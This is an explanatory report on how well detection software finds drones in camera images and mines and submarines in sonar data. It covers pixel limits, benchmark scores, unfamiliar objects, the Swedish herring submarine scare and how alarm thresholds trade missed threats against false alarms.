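A drone 0.35 metres wide, viewed through a 100 mm lens on a sensor with 5-micrometre pixels, spans (0.35 × 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.000005), or 7 pixels, at one kilometre and 28 pixels at 250 metres. The table also gives the drone's height, assumed to be 0.1 metres, and its width after software shrinks a 1,920-pixel frame to 640 pixels.

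| Distance | Width in pixels | Height in pixels | Width after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 28 | 8 | 9 |
| 500 m | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000 m | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 m | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

These are best cases, since haze, poor focus and movement all remove detail. A drone one kilometre away, crossing the view at 20 metres a second, blurs across 4 pixels in an exposure of a hundredth of a second.

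The last column shows how a system can lose detail from a good camera by shrinking its images. In *LRDDv3*, Peterson, Mayers and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice on 4K pictures of drones up to 200 metres away. Raising the input size from 640 to 1,920 pixels improved its score from 0.543 to 0.822, out of a perfect 1. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) accordingly sorts its test objects by their size after shrinking. A buyer should ask for the network's input size as well as the camera's resolution.

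A common rule of thumb for human viewers comes from the 1950s, when John Johnson of the US Army tested how much detail people needed to make out military targets through night-vision equipment. Converted to pixels, his results give a viewer a 50% chance of noticing an object when its shorter side spans about 2 pixels, of telling what kind of thing it is at about 8, and of telling the model at about 13. By that rule, someone looking at the drone from the side can just notice it at one kilometre and can tell that it is a drone at 250 metres. A parcel 10 centimetres wide hanging under it would span 2 pixels at one kilometre and 8 at 250 metres.

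Machines have much the same limit. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), a network analysing heat-camera video missed 71% of drones smaller than an 8-by-8-pixel square, 45% of those between 8 by 8 and 16 by 16, and 34% of those between 16 by 16 and 32 by 32. Seen from below, the example drone falls in the first group at one kilometre and the last at 250 metres.

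The same network also missed 69% of drones larger than 32 by 32 pixels, probably because they made up no more than 1% of the labelled examples. A person would find these drones the easiest to spot. An operator who sees an obvious drone with no box round it should therefore trust the picture over the software.

At long range, neither the detector nor the operator has much detail to work with. *UAV-DETR* (2026) shows a scene in which a bird and several drones are so far away that they look like similar dark spots, and most of the detectors it compares labelled the bird a drone. Laroca and colleagues found that their detector mistook distant rocks and plants on a hillside for drones, and they sometimes made the same mistake themselves when they looked at the enlarged boxes. Enlarging a picture on the screen adds no detail, so it would help to show operators how many original pixels they are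 looking at.

### Results on recent tests

Researchers usually rate detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Lowering the confidence score required to report a box finds more drones but also adds false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the share of reported boxes that are correct, averaged over all detection rates, and mAP is the mean of this figure over all labels. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual minimum is 50%, and the measure is then written mAP50.

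That minimum is harder to meet for small objects. If a box of 28 by 28 pixels is off by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the overlap is still 76%. The same error leaves a box of 7 by 7 pixels with an overlap of 34%, so the test counts the drone as missed and the detection as a false alarm. Lenhard and colleagues therefore also report results at a minimum of 25%.

| Test | Pictures | Measure | Best score |
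|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-vs-Bird, seven videos chosen by Laroca and colleagues | Ordinary video | mAP50 | 0.739 |
| LRDDv3, tested by Peterson and colleagues | Ordinary, from a flying camera | mAP50 | 0.822 |
| Det-Fly, using detectors that Peterson and colleagues trained on other collections | Ordinary, from a flying camera | mAP50 | 0.485 |
| CST Anti-UAV, tested by Lenhard and colleagues | Infrared | mAP at 25% overlap | 0.759 |

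The pictures differ too much between rows for the scores to be ranked. Even within the first row, scores for single videos ran from 0.449 to 0.989. Laroca and colleagues also swapped videos between training and testing partly according to how the detector performed, so 0.739 may be somewhat high. Without the tiles, the average was 0.552, although the tiles made results worse on the hillside video.

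A high mAP can also hide many misses, because it covers all settings while an operator uses only one. On CST Anti-UAV, a network with an mAP of 0.747 missed 54% of the drones at the setting Lenhard and colleagues used, while only 3% of its boxes were false. The network with the fewest misses still missed 42%, and 37% of its boxes were false. These figures are per frame, so a drone missed in half the frames may still produce a usable track. But misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because a drone that disappears against a wall stays hidden until it has passed the wall.

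Background made a large difference. The first of those networks missed 12% of drones over water and 22% against the sky, but 64% in scenes with buildings and 68% in urban areas. Cluttered backgrounds also make drones hard to track. In *CST Anti-UAV*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained 20 tracking programs on this collection and scored them on how well their boxes overlapped the drone and whether they detected when it left the view. The best scored 35.9%, compared with 67.7% for the best on an older collection with larger drones and plainer backgrounds.

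Darkness removes contrast from ordinary pictures and adds noise. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, simulated this noise in pictures of birds and drones. They reduced each picture to eight numbers and calculated an upper limit on the error rate of a program that uses those numbers to tell birds from drones. Severe speckle noise raised the limit from 15% to 38% for ordinary pictures and from 16% to 22% for infrared ones. The program starts with the object's exact position, so a real detector has a harder task.

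The effect of an unfamiliar type of drone is hard to isolate, because a new image collection usually brings new cameras and backgrounds too. Peterson and colleagues trained four detectors on other collections and tested them on Det-Fly, where the detectors scored between 0.330 and 0.485. They report that a more specialised detector has reached 0.966 on Det-Fly. Their own collection has 102,532 pictures from many places and in many kinds of weather, but it covers a narrow range of drones, which are small DJI models.

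Changing the camera can also make a detector less accurate. Lenhard and colleagues compared two infrared cameras that recorded the same flights from slightly different positions. When tested on the second camera's pictures, a network trained on that camera's pictures scored 0.690, while one trained on the first camera's scored 0.459. Another network, trained on grey infrared pictures, missed 99.9% of drones in a collection that differed mainly in showing heat as false colours and being filmed from the air. An airport that replaces a camera or changes its picture settings should test the detector again.

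Some of these faults are easy to see on the screen. In one recording, the infrared camera adjusted its contrast automatically and the detector lost a drone that remained visible. In another, the detector drew boxes around letters and numbers that the camera had added to the picture. Operators who know about such faults can report them, which gives engineers examples for retraining.

### What infrared cameras add

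Infrared cameras work in the dark, but drones are harder to detect in their images during thermal crossover, when a drone is about as warm as whatever is behind it. In tests by Lenhard and colleagues, the miss rate was 38% without crossover and 65% with it. Crossover affected more than half of the labelled drones in the collection.

Heat is less useful for telling drones from birds, since both are small and warm. *EGD-YOLO* (2025) gives their overlapping heat profiles as a reason to combine infrared with ordinary images. Raghavan and colleagues measured how much combining them might help for objects 12 to 16 pixels across. The upper limit on the error was 14.8% for ordinary images, 19.8% for infrared and 4.6% for both together.

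Most of that improvement may be an artefact of the longer combined description, which used sixteen numbers per object while the single ones used eight. When Raghavan and colleagues allowed the combination only eight numbers in total, its limit was 14.0%, barely better than ordinary pictures alone. A stronger reason to buy an infrared camera is that it works in the dark, when an ordinary camera does not.

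The two cameras must also point at the same place. In 16% of 264 pairs of pictures, the images were misaligned by more than the width of the object. Software that overlays the two pictures would then combine the drone in one with empty sky in the other.

### What event cameras add

Each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal only when its brightness changes, so the camera takes no complete pictures. It records the time of each signal to about a millionth of a second. Magrini and colleagues explain that this design almost eliminates motion blur and lets the camera capture a drone against a bright sky. If the camera is still, buildings and other fixed objects produce no signals. Rain, snow and very low light remain difficult.

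The precise timing also makes propellers detectable, because their blades cause a rapid, regular flicker that can still be picked up when the drone is too small to have a recognisable shape. *EventRadar* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an event camera with a long lens on a motorised mount that sweeps the sky without help from a radar. Moving the camera makes the whole background produce signals, so the software uses the mount's angles to place each signal on a fixed map of the surroundings. Buildings stay in place on this map, while a flying object moves across it. The software then checks each moving object for the regular flicker of propellers.

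At distances of 700 to 1,500 metres, the system missed only 0.9% of hovering drones. It missed 40% of those moving at 3 to 5 metres a second and 72% of those that appeared to be spinning. Speed reduced accuracy even at 100 metres, where the system's best guess matched the drone's position 96% of the time at 5 metres a second but only 23% at 10. A radar that discards stationary echoes has almost the opposite weakness, so combining the two is promising.

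The system also found the drone in the daytime, dusk and night recordings, whereas a rival program that did well in daylight found nothing at night. The main test used only recordings that contained a drone, so it didn't measure how often birds or an empty sky would trigger a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues recorded a kite, whose strongest rhythm was 20 beats a second compared with 136 for a drone, but they present this as a single example.

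### Objects that fit no label

A detector can only use the labels its designers gave it. *Towards Airborne Object Detection* (2026) describes 22,516 pictures sorted into aeroplanes, helicopters, drones and birds. A network trained on them has no label for a balloon. The network that Larrat tested had similar labels, so its high score doesn't show how it would handle other objects.

The problem arises partly from how the percentages are usually calculated. The network gives each label a raw score, which is higher when the label fits better. A formula called softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total for all labels. The percentages therefore add up to 100 even if every label fits badly. The scores below are invented.

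| Label | Raw score, clear drone | Raw score, balloon | Softmax result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 6 | −3 | 92% |
| Bird | 3 | −6 | 5% |
| Aeroplane | 2 | −7 | 2% |
| Helicopter | 2 | −7 | 2% |

The confidence depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same in both columns. The balloon matches every class poorly, but drone is the closest match, so the classifier labels it a drone with 92% confidence.

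Many YOLO networks instead convert each label's score separately. The clear drone then gets 99.8% and the balloon 4.7%, so the software discards the balloon's box and the operator never sees it. That avoids a false alarm but hides an object that might matter to an aircraft.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) studied both errors in everyday photographs in *FindMeIfYouCan*. Detectors were more likely to find an unfamiliar object if it resembled something on the list, as a fox resembles a dog, but also more likely to mislabel it. If the same holds in the sky, detectors will tend to mislabel an unusual drone and may miss an object unlike anything on the list.

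One remedy is to test whether each box the network has drawn contains something unfamiliar. Some tests look at the raw scores, where 6 and −3 are clearly different. Others compare the network's internal description of the object with those of its training examples. If the match is poor, the system shows "unknown" instead of a label.

Such a test can't help with an object that the detector didn't draw a box around. Montoya and colleagues found that a detector drew no boxes in 59% of the pictures in one image set commonly used to evaluate these tests. The usual measures leave those pictures out, so a test can score well while the system misses most of the unfamiliar objects. Buyers should ask what percentage of all unfamiliar objects the system marked as unknown, mislabelled or missed.

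The test can also give too many warnings. A distant gull that covers 7 pixels may match the training examples as poorly as a balloon does. A strict setting will therefore mark many ordinary birds and drones as "unknown", and operators will soon learn to ignore that label.

Designers can instead train the network with "unknown" as an extra label, although no set of examples can cover everything that might appear. Work on other sensors goes beyond adding a label. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) uses radar data to draw a boundary around all the known types and treats anything outside it as unknown. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) does something similar with radio signals, because new and modified drones keep appearing. The method also groups the unknown signals and learns the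 groups as new types. A person should check each group before it becomes a label, or the system may learn from its own mistaken groupings.

People can also deliberately deceive a detector, which is another reason not to act on its label alone. An "unknown" output is most useful when it makes the system keep tracking the object and show the operator its best image. Most people would immediately recognise a balloon 28 pixels across, but at 7 pixels the operator may not recognise it, and it is sensible to wait for a closer view or send someone to look.

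## Finding mines and submarines in sonar data

Light fades within a few metres in murky water, but sound can carry for kilometres, so mine hunters search with sonar first. They send down a diver or a vehicle with a camera only to inspect objects that look suspicious. Submarine hunters seldom get a picture and work mostly from sound.

### How sonar builds an image

A side-scan sonar moves at a fixed height above the seabed, often inside a torpedo-shaped body towed by a boat. John Femiani, a computer scientist who researches mine detection, explains in Asia Times that the sonar builds its image one thin line at a time. It sends a pulse of sound out to each side and measures the strength of the returning echoes. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so an echo that arrives after 0.053 seconds has come from 40 metres away. Each pulse produces one line, with brightness showing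 the strength of the echo at each distance. The sonar then moves forward and sends another pulse, and software places the new line beside the last.

The side of an object facing the sonar returns a strong echo, which appears as a bright patch in the image. The object also blocks sound from reaching the seabed behind it, leaving a dark shadow that points away from the sonar. The shadow can be more useful than the echo because its outline follows the object's profile and its length indicates the object's height.

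The sonar, the top of the object and the far end of the shadow lie on one straight line. Let *H* be the sonar's height above the seabed, *R* the distance along the seabed from the point below the sonar to the object, and *L* the length of the shadow. Similar triangles then give the object's height *h*:

*h* = *H* × *L* / (*R* + *L*)

With a sonar height of 10 metres, a range of 40 metres and a shadow of 2 metres, the object is about 0.48 metres tall (10 × 2 / 42). That is a plausible height for a mine, but also for a boulder or an oil drum lying on its side.

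The formula assumes a flat seabed. If the seabed behind the object slopes down by 5 centimetres per metre, the same object casts a shadow of about 2.5 metres, and the formula gives a height of 0.60 metres. A half-buried mine casts a shorter shadow and seems smaller than it is. An analyst who measures a shadow also needs to look at the seabed around it.

Side-scan images also get coarser with distance, because the beam spreads. A beam half a degree wide covers a strip 35 centimetres across at 40 metres and 87 centimetres across at 100 metres, and two objects within that strip appear as one. Synthetic aperture sonar avoids this by using software to combine the echoes of many successive pulses as if one long row of receivers had recorded them. A distant object stays in the spreading beam for longer, so more pulses reach it. This makes the row effectively longer, which compensates for the extra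 distance.

*SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026), a collection of synthetic aperture images, describes one such sonar that resolves 5 centimetres along the track at 240 kilohertz and another that resolves 3 centimetres at 450 kilohertz. The method works only if the sonar's path is known very precisely. Zhang writes that the vehicle has to travel slowly with millimetre-level control, and that rough seas can blur or ruin an image. The analyst should mark any area where the seabed looks smeared as unsearched, because a blurred image looks much the same whether or not it contains mines.

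### Detect, classify, identify

Mine hunting has three steps, each of which examines fewer objects using more evidence. At the detection step, software marks anything unusual in the sonar image as a contact. Femiani describes several ways to do this. Early programs looked for a bright patch next to a shadow. Other programs either build a statistical model of the normal seabed and mark whatever departs from it, or compare the image with templates of known shapes. A sonar operator can also mark contacts by eye, but that is slow when a survey produces thousands of images.

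At the classification step, automatic target recognition (ATR) software sorts the contacts into mine-like and harmless, and a trained analyst reviews the mine-like ones. "Mine-like" means only that the object's size and shape are consistent with a mine. Older ATR programs use measurements that engineers chose, such as the texture of the echo and the geometry of the shadow. Newer ones use neural networks that learn from labelled images.

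To identify an object, a diver or a vehicle with a camera goes to its position and establishes whether it is a mine, and often which type. This is the slowest step per object, so navies want few harmless contacts to reach it.

Suppose that detection finds 90% of the mines, classification keeps 85% of those, and identification recognises 95% of what remains. The search would then find 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 73%, of the mines. With 100 mines on the seabed, it would lose on average 10 at detection, 13.5 at classification and 3.8 at identification.

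| Step | Mines arriving | Mines passed on | Mines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Classification | 90 | 76.5 | 13.5 |
| Identification | 76.5 | 72.7 | 3.8 |

A person who checks only the final camera images never sees the 23.5% of mines lost at earlier stages. Even if that person made no mistakes, the search would find only 76.5% of the mines. The camera vehicle never visits what the software has dropped, and a camera cued by radar has the same limitation.

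Reviewing a sample of the discarded contacts can at least reveal that the software is discarding mines. Suppose it discards 2,000 contacts as harmless and 13 of them are mines. An analyst who reviews 200 of the 2,000 at random has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one mine. A sample of 200 is too small to clear the area, but finding one mine in it is reason enough to review all the discarded contacts or change the software's settings.

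Mines missed at detection are harder to catch later, because the system has no contact to review. A second pass from another direction helps with some of them, such as a cylinder that lay end-on to the sonar and returned little sound. It does little for a buried mine, which the second pass will probably miss for the same reason as the first. Multiplying the two chances of a miss would then greatly underestimate the chance that both passes fail, as it did for the radar and camera that the same bird could fool.

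### Recognition at a site the software has not seen

A navy may have to search seabed for which it has no labelled images, so a fair test of ATR software uses a location that was not in its training data. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, ran such a test with 500,000 image patches from three places with different depths and sea conditions. They trained networks on two of the places to classify whether a patch contained a target, then tested them on the third, and repeated this until each place had served once as the test site.

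Researchers in this field have mostly used small networks because they feared a large one would memorise the few available examples. Moore and colleagues tested that assumption with 14 networks of six designs. Three were convolutional designs, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas, and three were transformers. The team trained two small networks from earlier sonar research for comparison.

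Their first measure is average precision, scored out of 100. The second, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets found, and is high only if both shares are high. Slashes in the table separate results for different sizes of the same design, from smallest to largest.

| Design | Type | Size (millions of parameters) | Average precision | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
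| ResNet | Convolutional | 24 / 43 / 58 | 79.5 / 82.7 / 82.5 | 88.4 / 90.1 / 90.3 |
| ResNeXt | Convolutional | 23 / 58 | 79.9 / 89.5 | 88.9 / 90.0 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 28 / 88 | 57.2 / 84.4 | 74.6 / 91.2 |
| ViT | Transformer | 22 / 86 / 303 | 67.6 / 68.0 / 67.1 | 81.8 / 81.6 / 80.8 |
| Swin | Transformer | 28 / 87 | 73.3 / 84.7 | 85.9 / 92.2 |
| HiViT | Transformer | 37 / 78 | 67.9 / 69.8 | 84.1 / 84.4 |
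| TinyCNN, from earlier work | Convolutional | under 1 | 55.4 | 71.0 |
| ResNet18, from earlier work | Convolutional | 11 | 57.0 | 69.9 |

All 14 networks beat the two earlier ones. The largest ConvNeXt scored 27 points higher in average precision than the smallest, and the same gap was 11 points for Swin and almost 10 for ResNeXt. ResNet and HiViT gained little from size, and ViT gained nothing, although its largest version has 303 million parameters. In F1, which is closer to what an operator working at one alarm setting would notice, ResNeXt's gain was only about 1 point.

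Larger networks did better mainly when they were trained carefully. The networks in the table were trained first on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs, and then on sonar. When Moore and colleagues left out the photographs and the other measures against memorising, the largest versions of ResNet, ResNeXt and Swin scored lower than the smallest. Training first on photographs also helped more than training first on radar or ultrasound images, even though those look more like sonar. For the middle-sized ResNet, average precision was 54 with no earlier training, 66 with radar images and 74 with photographs. Moore and colleagues suspect that the photographs helped more because of their number and variety.

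A navy would probably get somewhat lower scores at a fourth site. Moore and colleagues chose the training settings based on results from the same three test sites. The best F1 uses the alarm threshold that worked best on the test data, but an operator in new waters has to set the threshold beforehand. The main results also combine all three sites into one score, which doesn't show how each network did at its worst site.

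A simpler program had selected the patches by looking for strong echoes, so the test left out mines that returned weak ones. The scores therefore measure the classification step and don't count mines missed at detection.

The test also contained an unusually high share of targets. Moore and colleagues adjusted the number of harmless patches until there were about 30 for every 7 targets, or roughly 3,500 targets among 18,500 patches per site. At each site, a network that found 92% of the targets and was correct in 92% of its alarms would miss 280 targets and raise 280 false alarms. Another set of images, which they used to monitor training, had 159 harmless patches per target. At that ratio, the same network with the same threshold would still find 92% of the targets, but only about one alarm in four would be correct. An analyst who expected nine in ten to be correct might conclude that the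 software had stopped working properly.

### What the scarcity of images does

Sonar images are slow to collect, and labelling them takes experts. *Sonar Image Datasets* (Gomes, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) lists two public collections of synthetic aperture images, with 129 and 611 images, and a public side-scan collection of 1,170 images made for mine detection.

SCTD 3.0 is much larger, with more than 10,000 image snippets that Zhang has been gathering since 2023 over mud, sand, gravel and rock. A day at sea often yields only a few dozen usable snippets. They show simple shapes such as spheres, cubes and cylinders, as well as real targets such as divers, fish cages and small boats. Each image has labels for the object's material, how far it is buried and how clear its shadow is, so a tester could check whether a network fails mostly on buried objects or on those with faint shadows.

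Even this collection has few examples of some objects. Zhang trained a recent YOLO network on it, and at 450 kilohertz the network scored a mean average precision of 0.906 for cones and 0.873 for cylinders. It scored zero for cubes, of which there were only two examples, and misclassified them as cylinders or lines. The collection also had 39 cylinders that returned strong, ringing echoes, and the network missed 52% of them. An overall score would hide both failures, so anyone judging ATR software needs the score for each type of object and the number of examples behind it.

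Some objects are difficult even with more examples. At 240 kilohertz, spheres had the lowest score, 0.423. Zhang's explanation is that spheres have blurred shadows and are easily covered by sand, so their echoes look like those of random lumps on the seabed. Cones with ringing echoes scored 0.981 at this frequency but 0.665 at 450 kilohertz, where ordinary cones did better. Zhang attributes the reversal partly to ringing fading faster at high frequency and partly to the small number of examples, but the scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

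These figures come from tests in which the training and test images had the same origin. Zhang writes that networks do much worse when the frequency, place or viewing angle changes, but gives no figures. A crew that fits a different sonar should therefore test the ATR software again, as an airport should after replacing a camera. Navies are interested in retraining such software quickly in new waters for the same reason.

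### Listening without sending a pulse

Submarine hunters often prefer passive sonar, because sending out a pulse would give away their position. They listen through hydrophones (underwater microphones). A vessel stands out from the background noise mainly because its machinery turns at regular speeds.

A pump or generator running at constant speed hums at fixed frequencies. Operators look for this hum on a display that shows frequency across the screen, time down it, and louder sounds as brighter points. A steady tone appears as a vertical line, and a tone that rises as the engine speeds up appears as a slanted one. Engineers call the method LOFAR, for low-frequency analysis and recording.

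A second clue comes from the propeller, whose blades churn the water into a broad hiss that swells and fades as each blade passes. Software can measure how often the hiss swells, a method called DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise). If the shaft turns 1.67 times a second and the hiss swells 6.69 times a second, the propeller has four blades.

Sonar operators detect some sounds better by ear and others better on a display. A tone too faint to hear can still show as a line, because the display collects several minutes of sound in one picture. Brief noises such as a clanking chain or a whale's call may leave only a smudge on the screen, but an experienced operator can recognise them at once by ear. But an operator can listen closely to only one or two hydrophones at a time, and attention fades over a long watch.

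Neural networks can classify recordings of ships, but most return only a label and a confidence figure. In *From Signals to Evidence*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that also reports its evidence. One network estimates the speed of the shaft, whether that speed is rising or falling, the rhythm of the blades and the tones of the machinery. A language model then lists these estimates in a fixed order before naming the type of vessel. An operator can compare each estimate with the lines on the display.

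The researchers trained and tested the system on simulated eight-second recordings of cargo ships, passenger ships, fishing vessels and motorboats. The simulation sent the sound through models of three Korean sea areas and added real ocean noise. When the vessel's sound was between about a third and three times as strong as the noise, the system identified the vessel type correctly 97.4% of the time. When the sound was 3 to 100 times weaker than the noise, accuracy was 86.1%. Two general-purpose audio models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, even after extra training on the same recordings.

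Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the label depended on the written evidence by replacing some of the estimates with false ones and leaving the sound unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply, and falsifying the machinery tones caused the largest drop of any single item. The written evidence therefore influences the label rather than being added afterward to justify it. But the system can also follow a false estimate that the recording contradicts, so the operator still has to compare the estimates with the recording.

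That comparison is harder in noise, where it matters most. In the weaker recordings, the system's estimates of the machinery tones were off by 11 hertz on average, compared with 1.5 hertz in the stronger ones. An operator may look for a tone at the stated frequency, find nothing there and reject a correct label. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a calibrated confidence figure to each estimate so that the operator knows which ones are worth checking.

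The simulated vessels were easy to tell apart because the higher of their two machinery tones fell in a separate range for each type: 115 to 145 hertz for fishing vessels, 145 to 175 for cargo ships, 175 to 205 for passenger ships, and 220 to 250 for motorboats. That tone alone was enough to identify the type, which is unlikely to be true of real ships. None of the four types was a submarine, and submarine builders try to remove these tones. For now, the useful part of the work is the form of the output, which would also suit a better-tested classifier.

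### The AUKUS algorithms on patrol aircraft

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are developing shared software for analysing underwater sound under AUKUS, their defence partnership. Their P-8 Poseidon patrol aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating hydrophones that send sound to the aircraft by radio. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), the software processes signals from ships, submarines, whales or unknown sources because there can be too much data for a person to handle in real time.

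The software has reached the three countries' aircraft at different times. In December 2023, Dstl, the British defence laboratory, announced that British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. In March 2025, the partners tested versions of their jointly developed algorithms against each other in an American exercise. The joint algorithms first flew on an Australian P-8A later that year, during the Talisman Sabre exercise.

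British P-8 aircraft do not yet carry the algorithms that the AUKUS partners developed for their P-8s, according to a page from the Royal Australian Air Force. In C4ISRNET's *AUKUS allies developing undersea capabilities they can field this year*, a British official said that an application to improve acoustic performance would go onto the country's P-8s within the year. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), an answer to Parliament on 2 June, said only that the partners had developed the algorithms. Eight days later, the defence minister Luke Pollard answered a follow-up question in *Boeing P-8* (Pollard, 2026), saying that Britain planned to fly them "in the future" and was meanwhile learning from its partners' experience. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reported that the US Navy also tested AI-powered sonar against submarines at the 2026 Rim of the Pacific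 exercise.

The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) quotes Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who leads work on responsible AI: "AI is a helper, not a decider." The crew does decide what to do next, but it may never consider a submarine that the software classifies as a whale. How much that matters depends on how often the software misses submarines. The governments have said that it finds submarines faster than human operators could alone, but in these announcements they do not give its miss rate or false alarm rate.

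### The Swedish navy and the herring

People can also build a wrong label into a detection system even when no software is involved. In October 1981, a Soviet submarine ran aground on the Swedish coast near a naval base. The Swedish navy began using more hydrophones to listen for others, and for years it kept hearing a sound it believed was typical of Soviet submarines.

In Radiolab's *Red Herring* (2021), Magnus Wahlberg, a Danish-based specialist in underwater sound, describes how the Swedish navy graded reports from one (definitely a submarine) to six (impossible to tell). A report with the "typical sound" automatically received a one. Helicopters dropped explosives where hydrophones picked up the sound, but in a month-long hunt in 1982 no submarine surfaced and nobody found wreckage. The reports continued after the Cold War ended, at 20 or 30 a year. In 1994 the Swedish prime minister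 complained to Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who denied that any Russian submarines were there.

The analysts' grading rule already defined the sound as certain proof of a submarine, so they took each failed search to mean that the submarine had escaped, not that they might have misidentified the sound. The navy also kept the recording secret for about 15 years, which kept it from the people most likely to recognise an animal.

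In 1996 the navy played the sound to a group of civilian scientists, including Wahlberg and the fisheries biologist Håkan Westerberg. Both immediately thought it could not be a submarine. It reminded Westerberg of frying bacon and Wahlberg of air bubbling from a hose, so they wondered which animal releases air under water and settled on herring. IFLScience's *For 15 Years Sweden Thought Enemy Submarines Were Invading Its Territory* describes the first test, in which Wahlberg bought a herring from a shop and recorded the sound it made when he pressed it. He played the recording to the navy, and it matched the sound they had played to the scientists.

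Wahlberg and Westerberg followed this with proper measurements in *Sounds produced by herring (Clupea harengus) bubble release* (2003). A herring's swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps it afloat, has an opening beside the anus. The researchers placed a fish in a chamber and lowered the pressure so that the gas expanded and escaped. They also recorded herring in a fish trap and at sea. The escaping gas made a chirp of 7 to 50 pulses, lasting 32 to 133 milliseconds, with the main frequency falling from about 4.1 to 3.0 kilohertz. They knew of no other sea animal that makes this sound.

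A chirp that short contains neither a steady machinery tone nor a propeller beat. If the grading rule had required one of those before a submarine could be called certain, the sound alone would not have received a grade of one. Herring also release gas when frightened, so the boats and explosions used in a submarine hunt may have caused more of the sound that prolonged it.

Herring don't explain every Swedish report. The submarine of 1981 was real, and the one the navy searched for in the Stockholm archipelago in 2014 turned out to be a broken buoy, according to The Moscow Times' *Sweden Spent $2M Hunting for Nonexistent ‘Russian Sub’* (2019).

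In 1982, a sonar operator recorded 26 minutes of propeller noise and reported a "certain submarine". According to an account from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, critics later ruled out a Soviet submarine because all of those had at least five propeller blades. Swedish defence authorities analysed the tape again in 2008 and concluded that the sound had probably come from the *Amalia*, a small surface ship with three blades. They could check the operator's label because somebody had kept the recording.

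## Setting the alarm threshold

The Swedish navy's grading rule worked as an alarm threshold, because any report with the "typical sound" went straight to the top grade. Detection software applies the same kind of rule to a numerical score. It rates how closely each track resembles a threat and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit that somebody has set. Lowering the limit catches more threats but also causes more false alarms from harmless objects such as gulls. No limit can prevent both missed threats and false alarms when the scores for threats and harmless objects overlap, as they do for small drones at long range.

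### The trade-off curve

Engineers plot this trade-off on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, named after early radar receivers. The horizontal axis shows the share of harmless objects that the system wrongly flags, and the vertical axis shows the share of threats that it catches. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. The strictest threshold is at the bottom left, where the system flags nothing, and the loosest is at the top right, where it flags everything. If a system only guesses, its curve is the straight diagonal between those corners, while a good system's curve rises steeply along the left side before it bends.

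The table shows points on one such curve for an invented airport system that tracks 10,000 objects a day, 5 of them hostile drones. In this example, the scores of hostile and harmless tracks form two bell curves of equal width, with centres about four standard deviations apart.

| Harmless tracks flagged | Hostile drones caught | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
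|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 95% | 100 | 4.75 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 10 | 4.1 | 29% |
| 0.036% | 72% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 | 3.0 | 75% |

Suppliers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. Although only one alarm in 22 is real at the 1% setting, the area here is 0.9975 out of a possible 1, which a buyer could easily mistake for near perfection. Most of that area comes from settings that no control room would use, because nine-tenths of the horizontal axis lies beyond the table's first row, where the system would raise more than 1,000 false alarms a day. It is better to ask for the far left of the curve, with the percentages converted into alarms a day.

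### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

A supplier might reasonably advertise the 1% setting as "95% detection, 1% false alarms". The system catches 95% of the 5 hostile drones, or 4.75 a day on average. It also flags 1% of the other 9,995 tracks, which adds about 100 false alarms. The operator gets about 105 alarms a day, and fewer than 5 of them are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 17 hours of staff time a day.

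If the system still catches 95% of the hostile drones, or 4.75 a day, half the alarms will be real only if false alarms also fall to 4.75 a day, which is about 1 in 2,100 harmless tracks. Moving the threshold can't achieve this, because on the curve above, half the alarms are real only at a setting that misses 28% of the hostile drones, or about 10 a week. Catching 95% with so few false alarms requires a different curve, which means a better sensor or a second one that makes different mistakes.

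Five hostile drones a day is also far more than most airports will ever see. Stijn Willem van 't Land studied drone use by terrorists, criminals, lone actors and states, and identified only 34 incidents between 2010 and 2025 (Leiden University, 2026). Van 't Land considers the threat limited for now. At an airport with one hostile drone a year, the same system would raise about 36,500 false alarms for each real one.

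The base rate also depends on what the alarm is for. *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (SmarterArticles, 2026) examines a report by the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing think tank. New York's police told the forum they record about 23,000 illicit drone flights a month, in a city that bans most take-offs. Micheal Torphy, an FBI official, told the forum that about 99.5% of the people his colleagues encounter are merely "careless and clueless". A system that alerts to any illegal drone in New York would have about 750 real cases a day to find. A system meant to alert only to hostile pilots would have very few, and would also need to judge intent.

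### Putting a price on each mistake

Suppose the software gives a track the probability *p* of being a hostile drone. If it raises an alarm, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the alarm is false, at a cost of C_false. If it stays silent, there is a chance of *p* that it has missed a threat, at a cost of C_miss. An alarm is worthwhile when silence has the higher expected cost:

- *p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false
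- *p* × (C_miss + C_false) > C_false
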